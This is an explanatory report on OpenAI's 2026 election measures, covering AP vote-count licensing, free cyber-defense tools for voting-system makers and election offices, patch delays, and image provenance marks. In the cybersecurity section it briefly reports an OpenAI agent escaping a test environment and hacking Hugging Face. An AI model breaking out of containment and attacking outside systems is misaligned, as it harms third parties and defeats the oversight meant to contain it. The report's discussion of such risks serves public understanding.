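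Nearly all of this evidence predates the Democracy Works integration, which OpenAI first described as live on 20 October. Forum AI published its results a week before OpenAI announced the partnership, and States United finished both rounds of its test by the end of February. ISD collected its answers in June, after the announcement but months before the launch. Dewey Square probably did its testing before the launch too, since NPR reported the results in October.

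Only the Post's test may overlap with the integration. Schaul and Duncan wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships "did not prevent significant errors", which is true, but their test is weak evidence of how well the data work. They did not say when they collected each guide, and they asked mainly about races and candidates. The integration probably does not cover those topics, so ChatGPT could have used the data perfectly and still put Burke County in the wrong district.

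None of the five tests isolates the effect of the integration. To do that, a tester would need to ask ChatGPT the same logistics questions shortly before and after the launch, and ask a chatbot without the data at the same times to account for other changes. The tester would also have to use the ChatGPT app. ISD tested GPT-5.5 through the developer interface, which may lack the election features that OpenAI adds to its consumer product, so a November repeat of its test could have missed the integration.

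## Live vote counts from the Associated Press

Democracy Works has no data on election results, so OpenAI turned to AP, a news agency that has counted American votes since 1848. OpenAI later reported that in 2024 ChatGPT had only encouraged people to check AP and other news sources for results. In 2026, ChatGPT was supposed to provide the vote counts itself.

### How AP counts votes and calls races

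AP's count begins with about 4,000 stringers, temporary freelancers who get vote totals from county clerks and other local officials. They pass the totals to AP's vote entry centres, where clerks enter them into a database, according to PBS's *How the AP counts the votes on election night*. Other clerks watch the websites where many states and counties post results. AP then checks the numbers several times. ABC News reported that the whole operation involved nearly 5,000 people in 2024.

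AP calls a race, or declares its winner, separately from counting the votes. Its analysts do this when they conclude that the trailing candidates cannot catch up. They look at how many votes remain and how people cast them, because mail ballots and election-day ballots often favour different parties. PBS's *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* explains that since 2020, Democrats have been more likely to vote by mail and Republicans more likely to vote in person on election day. AP therefore expects an early Republican lead to shrink if a state counts its election-day ballots first.

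AP does not make projections or name "apparent" winners, according to MPR News' *FAQ* (2024). Its analysts wait until they are certain before declaring a winner. In 2000, the television networks declared that George W. Bush had beaten Al Gore and then retracted the call, whereas AP never called the race.

AP also sometimes declares a winner as soon as polls close, before there is any vote count, if evidence such as a state's voting history and surveys of voters leaves no real doubt (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2022).

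AP declared winners in nearly 7,000 races in the 2024 general election and says 99.9% of those calls were correct, which implies about seven errors. The figure covers only declared winners, and a candidate who leads in an accurate partial count can still lose.

### What OpenAI licensed

The two companies announced their agreement on 27 May, the same day as the May plan. According to Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026), the agency agreed to supply "vote count results data" for national, state and local races "in major American cities". The limit to major cities probably applies only to local races. If so, the agreement would not cover a council race in a small city like Clarksburg, West Virginia, and ChatGPT would have to search the web for the result.

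The agreement took effect immediately and lasts through the 2028 general election, so it also covers the next presidential primaries. AP's announcement does not include a price.

| | Who produces it | When | In the published US terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | AP, from local officials' totals | from the close of polls | yes |
| Race call | AP's analysts | when they are certain, sometimes as polls close | not mentioned |
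| Certified result | local and state officials | days or weeks later | not mentioned |

Certified numbers probably reach ChatGPT anyway. Google, which also shows AP's results, says certified counts are added to the data as they arrive and updates stop once a state has certified. But OpenAI acknowledged in the October update that election officials "remain the authority" on certified results.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT also had AP's race calls. OpenAI promised "live vote counts" in May and used the same words in October, without mentioning calls. But David Scott, who runs AP's elections work, said the agreement would help OpenAI tell people "who Americans have picked to lead the nation", which a running count cannot do until it is nearly finished. WPXI reported on the morning of the midterms that ChatGPT would be "using the AP for calling elections", though the sentence is loosely worded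 and none of the other reports found mentions calls. AP normally delivers its calls to customers together with the counts, so ChatGPT probably had both.

Whether the data includes race calls matters because the obvious question on the night of 3 November was who had won the House. A party needs 218 of the 435 seats. With race calls, software can add up the seats each party has won and count those still open. With vote counts alone, it can only add up the seats in which each party is ahead, and some of those leads will disappear by morning. A chatbot without race calls would also have nothing to report in a race that AP had called at poll closing, even though news sites already had a winner.

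### How a correct count can mislead

Consider an invented race between two candidates, A and B, in a state where AP expects 1,000,000 votes. Officials have counted 400,000 of them, and A leads by 54% to 46%, or 32,000 votes. That looks comfortable. To draw level, though, B needs only 52.7% of the 600,000 votes still to come. Suppose B gets 53% of them, and that they arrive in an even mix through the night:

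| Votes counted | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 216,000 | 184,000 | A by 32,000 |
| 700,000 | 357,000 | 343,000 | A by 14,000 |
| 900,000 | 451,000 | 449,000 | A by 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 498,000 | 502,000 | B by 4,000 |

Every row is correct when it appears, and A is ahead in all but the last. Someone who asked ChatGPT three times during the evening could have heard each time that A was winning. If they then woke up to a victory for B, they might suspect fraud, even though the lead changed only because officials finished counting.

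Similarly, in Pennsylvania in 2020, Donald Trump led by more than 600,000 votes early on the morning after the election and claimed that he had won. Joe Biden won the state by about 80,000 votes once officials had counted the mail ballots.

The expected total is only an estimate, since nobody knows the exact turnout on election night. If AP had set it 100,000 too high in the invented race, the third row would be the final result and A would have won by 2,000.

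AP might not call the race even when the count reaches the last row. B's margin is 0.4 percentage points, and states such as Florida and Pennsylvania automatically recount statewide races that finish within half a point. AP might well wait for the recount, so the count would be complete but there would be no declared winner or certified result.

### What a chatbot has to add

A user who asks "Who's winning?" needs to know more than "A leads B by 54% to 46%". They also need to know how much of the vote officials have counted, what kind of ballots remain, and whether AP has called the race. If A is a Republican in a state that counts election-day ballots first, a good answer early in the evening might be "As of 9:40 pm, A leads 54–46 with about 40% of the expected vote counted. Most of the remaining ballots came by mail, and those have tended to favour Democrats, so the lead may shrink. AP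 has not called the race."

Each of these additions can change what the user should conclude. The share counted shows how much the lead could change, but not in which direction. If the missing ballots came from A's strongest counties, the same 40% would make A's position safer than it looks. The race call is the most useful addition because AP's analysts have already weighed the others. "AP has not called the race" means that the analysts are not yet certain, possibly because they have too few votes to go on. Users could easily misread it as meaning that the race is close.

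The answer should include the time of the vote count because text in a ChatGPT conversation normally doesn't update the way a news site's results table does. A user who scrolls back at midnight, or forwards a screenshot, may mistake a figure from 9:40 pm for the current one.

AP's data can supply some of this. Google's results feature, for example, shows the vote totals alongside AP's estimate of the share of votes counted. The type of ballot outstanding is harder to show because it varies by state and often takes a sentence or two to explain. OpenAI has not documented which of these details ChatGPT includes, or whether users see AP's figures in a fixed display or in text that the model writes.

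A fixed display would be safer than generated answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan it filed with Brazil's election authority in August, that the same prompt can produce different answers and that answers can be inaccurate or incomplete. Even with AP's feed, one person might read that candidate A "leads" while another who asks at the same minute reads that A "is set to win", and a count can support only the first statement.

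### Brazil's count

AP's announcement covers only its US results. OpenAI has promised AP vote counts for both the US and Brazil, and Axios also reported that the plan includes Brazil. Neither AP nor OpenAI has published separate terms for Brazil, so it is unclear whether the service will continue for the country's municipal elections in October 2028.

OpenAI has not explained where AP gets its Brazilian figures either. They almost certainly come from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE). Brazilians vote on electronic machines. When voting ends, each machine produces a tally, which election staff send to the TSE's system. The TSE adds up the tallies and publishes running totals online within hours. Because the TSE publishes the whole count, AP doesn't need thousands of stringers in Brazil, and its 2022 news stories relied on the TSE's figures.

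If that is right, AP relays Brazil's official count, which anyone can look up, whereas in the United States it assembles the national count itself. Using AP for Brazilian results would then be convenient for OpenAI and might add a short delay, but it would do little to improve accuracy.

ChatGPT may also have used the court's figures directly. Bruno Lewicki, OpenAI's head of public policy for Latin America, said in Folha de S.Paulo's *Brasil será o grande teste para o uso de IA em eleições* (2026) that the company had worked harder during the election period to include quality journalism and official sources such as the TSE. (Folha discloses that it has a commercial agreement with OpenAI.) A reply that combined AP's feed with a TSE page found through web search could contain two slightly different totals, each correct when it was recorded.

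Brazil has no mail ballots, but partial counts there also mislead because some regions report earlier than others. In the 2022 presidential runoff, Jair Bolsonaro led the early count, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva overtook him only after about two-thirds of the vote was in. A useful answer about a partial count would mention which regions were still missing. The share counted is more certain than in the United States because the TSE knows how many machines have yet to report.

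To win in the first round, a candidate for president or governor needs more than half of the valid votes, which exclude blank and spoiled ones. Someone who finished first on 4 October with 46% had only advanced to the second round. A model that treated the race like most American ones, where whoever gets the most votes wins, could easily call that person the winner.

### How it performed on election night

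OpenAI promised the feature for "this fall". The first public sign that it was available is the October update, which describes it in the present tense but gives no start date. ChatGPT therefore probably had AP's counts for the Brazilian runoffs on 25 October and the US midterms on 3 November, but whether it had them for Brazil's first round on 4 October is unknown.

News searches covering both countries found no report of how the feature performed on any of those nights. WPXI's article appeared shortly after 9 am Eastern time on 3 November, hours before there were any results to report. It says OpenAI planned to keep its Election Operations Center, a team watching for misuse and other problems, active until all the votes were in. The team would have been available to deal with a faulty result, but nothing public shows whether it needed to.

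The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went badly wrong. Reporters would probably have noticed if ChatGPT had widely named the wrong winner in a prominent Senate race. The more probable failure is an answer that gave the right count but left out that 60% of the vote was still uncounted, and reporters would be much less likely to notice that. Anyone who saved timestamped answers from ChatGPT could still check them against what AP had published at those times. Asking ChatGPT about the same races now would not help, because the counts are complete.

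## Cybersecurity help for voting-system makers and election offices

OpenAI also offered security tools to voting-system makers and election offices. The offer changed between May and October, and early news reports mixed up who was getting what.

In the May plan, OpenAI said it had offered two products, Codex Security and Trusted Access for Cyber, to voting-system manufacturers registered with the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). It offered less to state officials, saying only that it was "engaging" the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors so that states would be briefed on its tools and on what the latest models could do. The plan did not include any prices.

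The October update describes a wider offer. Manufacturers and state election authorities could now get "special access to models for cyber defense at no cost", and OpenAI was also working with "elections services vendors", a group it did not define. (The sentence could also mean manufacturers registered with both the EAC and the states, but that reading is less natural.)

Axios opened its May report by saying that OpenAI was offering its products to "state officials", although a bullet point further down correctly named the manufacturers. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI had made the tools available to election officials. Both descriptions are wrong for the May plan but close to the October offer.

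OpenAI did not say in either text which manufacturers or states, if any, had accepted its offer, so uptake is unknown. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using the company's security programme. It cites cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement as examples.

### Daybreak, Codex Security and Trusted Access for Cyber

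Daybreak is OpenAI's overall security programme, including its models, tools and outside partners. Codex Security is a tool within it that looks for flaws in source code. Trusted Access for Cyber is a vetting scheme that lets approved people use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI vets applicants because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or someone planning a break-in. The standard safeguards therefore block some legitimate work. Individuals and organisations can apply for looser ones, but OpenAI reviews each application and does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access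 on to customers.

In August OpenAI split this access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for jobs such as code review and patching, while Daybreak Red offers specially trained models that will also build working attacks to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced test requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2%. Most of the gap is due to Sol refusing requests rather than lacking the skill to complete them. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders and has not said which tier election authorities get for free.

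Codex Security's method is easiest to follow with an example. Ballot scanners save a record of each ballot and shuffle the records, so that nobody can match the tenth ballot to the tenth voter. Suppose a manufacturer's shuffle is predictable. Following the steps in OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the manufacturer would connect its code and the work would go like this:

1. The tool reads the code and drafts a threat model, which describes what attackers could reach and what needs protecting. Engineers can edit it, for instance to add that the order of the ballots must stay secret.
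2. The tool searches the code for ways around those protections and flags the shuffle.
3. It tries to reproduce the problem in an isolated environment, perhaps by shuffling test ballots and recovering their order. This weeds out false alarms.
4. It proposes a patch, such as a better source of random numbers.
5. An engineer reviews the patch and decides whether to use it. Codex Security does not change the code on its own.

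The engineers' edit in the first step could matter a great deal here. A scanner with a weak shuffle still counts every vote correctly, so a tool might miss the flaw if it has no information about ballot secrecy.

The cloud version works with code stored on GitHub, a commercial hosting service. That may deter manufacturers that keep their code in-house, though OpenAI also offers a version inside its Codex programming app.

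### Which election systems the offer reaches

Election offices depend on several separate systems, and different organisations build and run them.

| System | What it does | Who mainly builds or runs it | May plan | October update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machines and scanners | Record and count votes | Registered manufacturers | Tools offered | Free access offered |
| Registration databases | Hold the list of voters | States | Briefings | Free access for state authorities |
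| Electronic poll books | Check voters in at polling places | Specialist vendors and counties | Not mentioned | Possibly, through "elections services vendors" |
| State results websites | Publish unofficial totals | States | Briefings | Free access for state authorities |
| County networks and websites | Run local elections and publish local totals | Counties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The May offer reached very few companies. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC)'s *Registered Manufacturers* (2025) has nine entries. Poll books fall under a separate EAC programme, and *ESTEP Registered Manufacturers* (2026) lists four companies, including KNOWiNK and Tenex. The May offer excluded poll-book makers that appeared only on that list.

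Counties do most of the work of running elections, but neither text offers them anything directly. They had other ways to get the same tools. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offers every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half price, under an agreement starting on 1 October. Local governments could also apply for part of a $1 billion programme of subsidised access, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

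Manufacturers own the software in voting machines, so under OpenAI's rules a state would need permission to test it. Codex Security also needs the source code. The states' free access is more useful for systems they control, such as registration databases.

The damage from an attack would depend on the system. If hackers deleted names from a registration database, the affected voters could cast provisional ballots, which officials count after checking eligibility. If poll books failed, staff could switch to paper lists, though lines would grow. Hackers could make a results website show the wrong candidate ahead without changing any ballots. To change the count itself, they would have to get into the voting machines or the computers that add up the machines' totals.

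Officials keep those counting systems off the internet, as StateTech's *How state and local governments are securing 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes in Nebraska. But data still has to move in and out. WHYY's *Despite reassurances, election security risks continue to mount* describes how workers carry memory cards from polling places to a central computer, which adds up the totals. Someone then copies the results onto a USB stick and plugs it into an online computer.

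In research published by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, two computer scientists described a flaw in Georgia's touchscreen machines that could let malware spread from a county's central computer to every touchscreen in the county, without an attacker having to touch each machine.

### Why a known flaw can survive an election

Staff can often install a security update on an office computer the day it comes out. Updating voting systems takes longer because the Election Assistance Commission certifies them in a particular configuration. The commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* requires manufacturers to report changes to certified systems and, when necessary, submit them for new testing.

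Federal certification is officially voluntary, but manufacturers can hardly avoid the standards behind it. According to a joint FAQ by manufacturers that Hart InterCivic published, 38 states and Washington, DC, use some part of those standards in their own certification.

Even minor changes to a voting system need approval. The Election Assistance Commission's *CBG-CV25-5* (2025) records that when a network switch used with one system went out of production, the system's maker had to get approval to use the replacement model. The commission's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025) explains that a test laboratory must review and endorse such minor changes before the agency approves them. Larger changes must be tested as modifications.

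Small software fixes can qualify for limited testing. The Election Assistance Commission's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019) allowed this if a change did not affect accuracy or harm security and a laboratory could review it in less than about 100 hours. That notice interpreted an earlier version of the manual, so the current limit may differ.

A manufacturer that started looking for flaws when the October update appeared had almost no chance of getting a fix into machines in time for the midterms. One that accepted help in May had 160 days, which might have been enough for a small patch.

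Certification is only part of the delay, because states have their own approval rules and someone then has to install the update on each affected device. An update can take years to reach voting machines. In Georgia, for example, researchers disclosed in 2022 that the state's ballot scanners had a shuffling flaw like the one in the example above. The manufacturer, Dominion Voting Systems (now Liberty Vote), released a patch the next year, when about 21 states used the software. Gibson (2026) reported in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* that Georgia's secretary of state's office had made no "significant software updates since 2019".

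Codex Security would not have helped Georgia, because people had already found the flaw and Dominion had fixed it. Gibson also found that no central database tracks which jurisdictions install such updates, so the number of places still exposed is uncertain.

Some of this slowness is justified. A rushed patch could introduce a counting error, and independent testing makes it harder for a manufacturer, or a hacker inside its network, to slip bad code into thousands of machines just before a vote. But the delay also means a known flaw may stay in use through one or more elections.

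### How serious the AI threat is

Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, tested Georgia's flaw by giving a publicly available AI assistant the 2022 research and ballot records from the state's May primary. The assistant undid the shuffle and identified the other records he needed to match names to ballots, according to Fortune's *'It’s really embarrassing that this is still a possibility'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Gibson put the cost at roughly $20 in AI credits and reported that Springer demonstrated the matching with 2,200 votes in two counties.

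The flaw exposes how people voted but does not let anyone change their votes. Georgia's officials said they had given counties guidance and would hold back some election data in November. Springer's assistant started from a published description of the problem, so his test is evidence that AI makes known flaws easier to exploit. It provides little evidence about how well AI finds new ones in voting software.

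AI has found new flaws in other software. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt the computer's memory and break out of a sandbox meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also used the model to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which it did not name. Those flaws could give attackers more control over a computer than they should have.

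OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to people and organisations it has approved, through Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, over the summer after the model reached "critical" hacking ability in safety testing.

OpenAI's examples did not include voting software. But election offices and manufacturers use browsers and operating systems, so flaws of this kind could let attackers into registration databases, results websites and the computers manufacturers use to write their code.

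*Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, published in April 2026 by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a decade of work that followed Russian attempts to get into state registration databases in 2016. Most states now monitor their networks, keep regular backups and require more than a password to log in to those databases. States also require fallbacks such as pre-printed ballots and paper poll books. In 2016 a quarter of all votes were cast on machines with no paper record, but nearly every vote now has one.

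In response to Claude Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, the Brennan Center argued that AI-assisted attacks differed "only in degree" from what officials had prepared for. That still seems right for the count itself, because no model can rewrite a stored paper ballot over the internet. The argument is less reassuring for online systems. A small county's network may have been safe partly because few skilled hackers had reason to spend time on it, and that protection weakens if AI makes attacks easy.

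Paper records also have gaps. Gibson reported that Louisiana still used paperless machines statewide on election day, and that 23% of registered voters lived in places where in-person voters had to use touchscreens that print a ballot. Studies have found that voters often miss mistakes on those printouts, so a manual recount could be accurate and still include votes that a hacked machine had changed.

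Gibson found no credible evidence that anyone has hacked an American election result. Philip Stark, a statistician who developed a method for auditing paper ballots, compared a flaw to a key under the doormat, whose presence does not mean that anybody has used it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

OpenAI argues for sharing hacking ability because defenders have limited time to fix their systems before attackers get equally good models. Defenders have some advantages, since manufacturers can read their own source code and a single patch can protect customers in many states. But an attacker may need only one flaw and does not have to wait for a test laboratory.

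*Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, an essay about the midterms, argued that officials should assume adversaries already had models like Mythos. If they did, defenders had lost part of their head start before OpenAI's May plan. The essay urged Anthropic to add election technology to the critical systems it was testing, and the Brennan Center made a similar request. OpenAI's offer to manufacturers was roughly what the essay and the Brennan Center had asked of Anthropic.

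How quickly people can install fixes probably matters more than who has the better model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. It reports that OpenAI's work on open-source software found 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers accepted 143. That is one accepted patch for every six issues, even though this software needs no government approval. Some of the other issues may have been duplicates or false alarms, and some fixes may still be on the way.

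Voting machines are harder to patch than registration databases and results websites. A published fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw in machines that haven't yet received it. The databases and websites are more exposed to the internet, but the EAC's voting-system certification doesn't cover them, so staff can often repair them much faster. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's tools could probably have done the most good on those systems. Offering the tools only to manufacturers in May made more sense as preparation for 2028.

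Faster repairs also require people and money. *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), from the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, warned in August that many of the state's election systems were "teetering on the edge of failure". An office in that position may already know about more problems than it can fix, and free scanning would find more.

The tools also carry some risk. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whelan (2026), in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, cited the incident as a warning for elections. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems. For an election office, that means testing a copy of the registration database instead of the real one, especially during voting.

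### Less help from the federal government

OpenAI made its offer while the federal government was cutting back its own help. The Department of Homeland Security had designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, which gave states and counties access to federal cybersecurity services, according to congressional testimony by the Brennan Center (2026). Between 2018 and 2024, the federal government also provided more than $1 billion to update election technology.

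The Trump administration has since withdrawn much of this support. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the cuts. The National Association of Counties (NACo) reported that the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit that warns state and local governments about cyber threats, lost all its federal funding.

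Federal research on voting machines shrank as well. Executives at Mojave Research, a security company, said its government work ended abruptly after it found flaws in election systems but no evidence that anyone had altered votes. The executives linked the pressure on them to Kurt Olsen, an adviser to President Trump (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended*).

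By contrast, an executive order in June told agencies to give state and local governments more access to cybersecurity tools and ordered a voluntary clearinghouse to help find flaws and distribute patches, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The committee's summary names hospitals, banks and utilities as examples of who would benefit, but not election offices.

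In September, OpenAI began a pilot with MS-ISAC that combines Daybreak access with training for state and local security staff. The pilot focuses on the public sector and water systems, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention elections.

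## Watermarks and signed metadata on AI-generated images

Fake images can mislead voters. OpenAI's main response in its May plan was to mark the images its tools make, so that people and software can recognise them later. It uses two marks, both invisible to someone looking at the image. One is a signed record attached to the file in the C2PA format, which is named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The other is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark embedded in the pixels.

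OpenAI began attaching C2PA signed metadata to images in 2024. It added SynthID watermarks on 19 May 2026, eight days before the May plan, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The October update mentions neither.

### How the signed record works

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photo of a packed campaign rally. Marking it with C2PA takes four steps:

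1. OpenAI's software writes some statements about the image, such as which tool made it, when, and that AI generated it. Together these form a claim.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture, and ties it to the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key that only OpenAI holds, and adds a certificate linking the signature to OpenAI.
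4. It packs everything into the image file as a "manifest".

A program that reads the manifest recomputes the hash to see whether the picture has changed, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. The hash would no longer match if someone had enlarged the crowd with an ordinary photo editor, and the signature check would fail if they had rewritten the claim to name a camera as the source.

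A screenshot of an image lacks the original's signed manifest because the phone saves only the pixels on its screen, as a new file. The new file contains no broken signature for a program to detect, so it looks like any image that never had a manifest. Converting the original file or uploading it to a social network often removes the manifest too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent".

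An intact manifest can show that OpenAI issued the record, but not that a caption describes the picture truthfully. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, also found security flaws in the standard, which lets manufacturers leave parts of a file unprotected. The researchers changed the location recorded in a Pixel phone's photo without a checking program detecting the change. Programs that met the standard sometimes gave different results for the same image. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid.

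Signatures can also expire. An image from a C2PA pilot at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Most of these flaws threaten the standard's other use, proving that a real photo is real. They matter less for OpenAI's purpose, because someone passing off an AI image as a photograph can remove the manifest by taking a screenshot instead of forging it.

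### How the watermark works

SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that the encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, in a pattern that depends on the image and should be invisible to people. The decoder scores how likely an image is to contain the watermark, without needing the original. During training, the developers alter the images between encoding and decoding, for example by compressing or rotating them, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes.

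The software reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more faint watermarks but raises more false alarms. Gowal and colleagues set theirs so that the software would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, even after heavy alteration. At that setting, a platform that scanned a million unmarked images would wrongly flag about 1,000.

They then marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 everyday changes to them:

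| Changes to the image | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All 30 changes, at random strengths | 99.98% |
| All 30 changes, at full strength | 99.72% |
| Several changes combined, at full strength | 98.06% |

The best rival watermark in the test reached 90.6% at random strengths. However, these are Google's results for its own product, and the researchers chose strengths that left the pictures looking reasonable. The results are for a version that Google offers to partners. OpenAI probably uses that version or a closely related one, but it hasn't published its own robustness figures. OpenAI is more cautious than Google and warns in its help pages that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable.

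Watermarks also survive everyday changes more easily than deliberate attacks. Someone can run a marked picture through another AI image generator, which redraws it and may remove the watermark. Attackers can also search for tiny changes that make the decoder give the wrong result. Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security is impossible and that they had tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. The high scores therefore apply to a supporter who crops the rally picture and shares it, and much less to a professional trying to remove the watermark.

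### Why OpenAI uses both, and what they cover

A screenshot of the rally picture loses the manifest but probably keeps the watermark. A checker can still tell that the image came through an OpenAI tool, but may no longer be able to tell when or which model made it, because those details are stored in the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, suggests including a pointer to the manifest in the watermark so that software can recover the lost record.

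Coverage depends on the type of media:

| Medium | Mark | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Images | C2PA and SynthID | Some older models offered to developers, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5 |
| Audio | SynthID, announced 31 July | Very short or heavily altered clips |
| PDFs | C2PA | Screenshots and converted files |
| Text | A separate watermark in the EU, announced 5 October | Off by default elsewhere |
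| Video | None listed | OpenAI has discontinued its Sora video app |

Text that an American wrote with ChatGPT to mislead people about the midterms would therefore normally have had no watermark. Developers can turn on the text watermark in any country, but someone planning to deceive voters has no reason to. Images made before 19 May also lack SynthID, and coverage varies for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

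How OpenAI marks video is less clear than the table suggests. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated a clip in September with sora-2 through OpenAI's developer site. The clip carried a C2PA manifest but no SynthID watermark, so a screen recording would have removed its only invisible mark.

### OpenAI's verification tool

In May, OpenAI previewed a public tool for checking images, and it later extended the tool to audio and PDFs. A user uploads a file, and OpenAI reports whether it contains a C2PA manifest or a SynthID watermark. Developers can run the same kind of check from their own software. OpenAI limits how many files they can submit, but newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for a higher limit.

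According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a C2PA manifest counts as a positive result only if it passes the technical checks, names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. The tool treats the SynthID watermark as separate evidence, so a file can pass on SynthID and fail on C2PA.

OpenAI has become more careful about what a positive result means. In June it told users on its help page that if the tool found either mark, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools". By November it said that an OpenAI tool had "likely processed" the content, and that the mark alone did not show how much of it AI had generated or edited.

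The difference could matter in an election. If someone takes a real photo of a long queue at a polling place and asks ChatGPT to brighten it, the edited copy should carry OpenAI's marks. The tool would correctly report them, and a politician embarrassed by the queue could present the result as proof that the picture was fake. The photographer's original would show that the queue was real, but the tool can't find it.

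If the tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion. The image may have lost its marks, come from an unsupported model or predate the marks. It may also come from another company, because the tool looks only for OpenAI's signals. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked a picture from Google's Gemini and one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool found nothing in the Gemini picture, while Google's check found SynthID in both.

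Most people reach Google's check by asking the Gemini chatbot, which can give contradictory answers. In January The Intercept (2026) used it on a doctored photo of an arrested activist that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, even in a cropped copy, but its answers about the image were contradictory. A dedicated tool that returns a fixed result avoids the risk of conflicting answers.

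### Why "no mark found" proves little

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a fact-checker collects 1,000 images about an election, and 300 of them are AI-made. OpenAI's tools produced 90 of those 300, and 81 of the 90 still have a readable mark. The fact-checker runs all 1,000 images through OpenAI's detection tool. For simplicity, assume the tool raises no false alarms.

| | AI-made | Real | Total |
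|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| No mark found | 219 | 700 | 919 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Every marked image is AI-made, so finding a mark is very informative. But 219 of the 919 unmarked images, or 24%, are also AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 30% to 24%.

A stronger watermark would barely help, because almost all the missed images come from other companies' tools. If all 90 OpenAI images had kept their marks, 210 of the remaining 910 images (23%) would still be AI-made. If every AI company marked its images, 90% of the marks survived, and one tool could read them all, 30 of the 730 unmarked images (4%) would be AI-made.

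Even that figure holds only if people who make fakes use tools that mark them. Someone who intends to deceive can remove the marks or choose a generator that never adds any. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing metadata, checkers would have to treat its absence as suspicious, and that this works only if real content carries metadata too. In the example, if cameras had signed the 700 real photos and 630 of those signatures had survived, only 289 images would have no mark of any kind. Of those, 219, or 76%, would be AI-made, so a missing mark would be a good reason for doubt. But most photographs in 2026 had no such signature, and those that did could easily lose it on the way to a voter's phone.

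### California's AI Transparency Act

California has a similar plan, which State Assembly staff described in a bill analysis as labelling all AI-generated content, labelling a significant portion of real content, and displaying the labels prominently online. The state's 2024 AI Transparency Act covers the first step. Lawmakers postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms and camera makers, as Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains.

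When it took effect, the act applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users and were publicly accessible in California. It had three main requirements:

- Companies had to put a hidden disclosure that software can detect in the images, video and audio their systems produced.
- They had to give users the option of adding a visible disclosure.
- They had to offer the public a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems.

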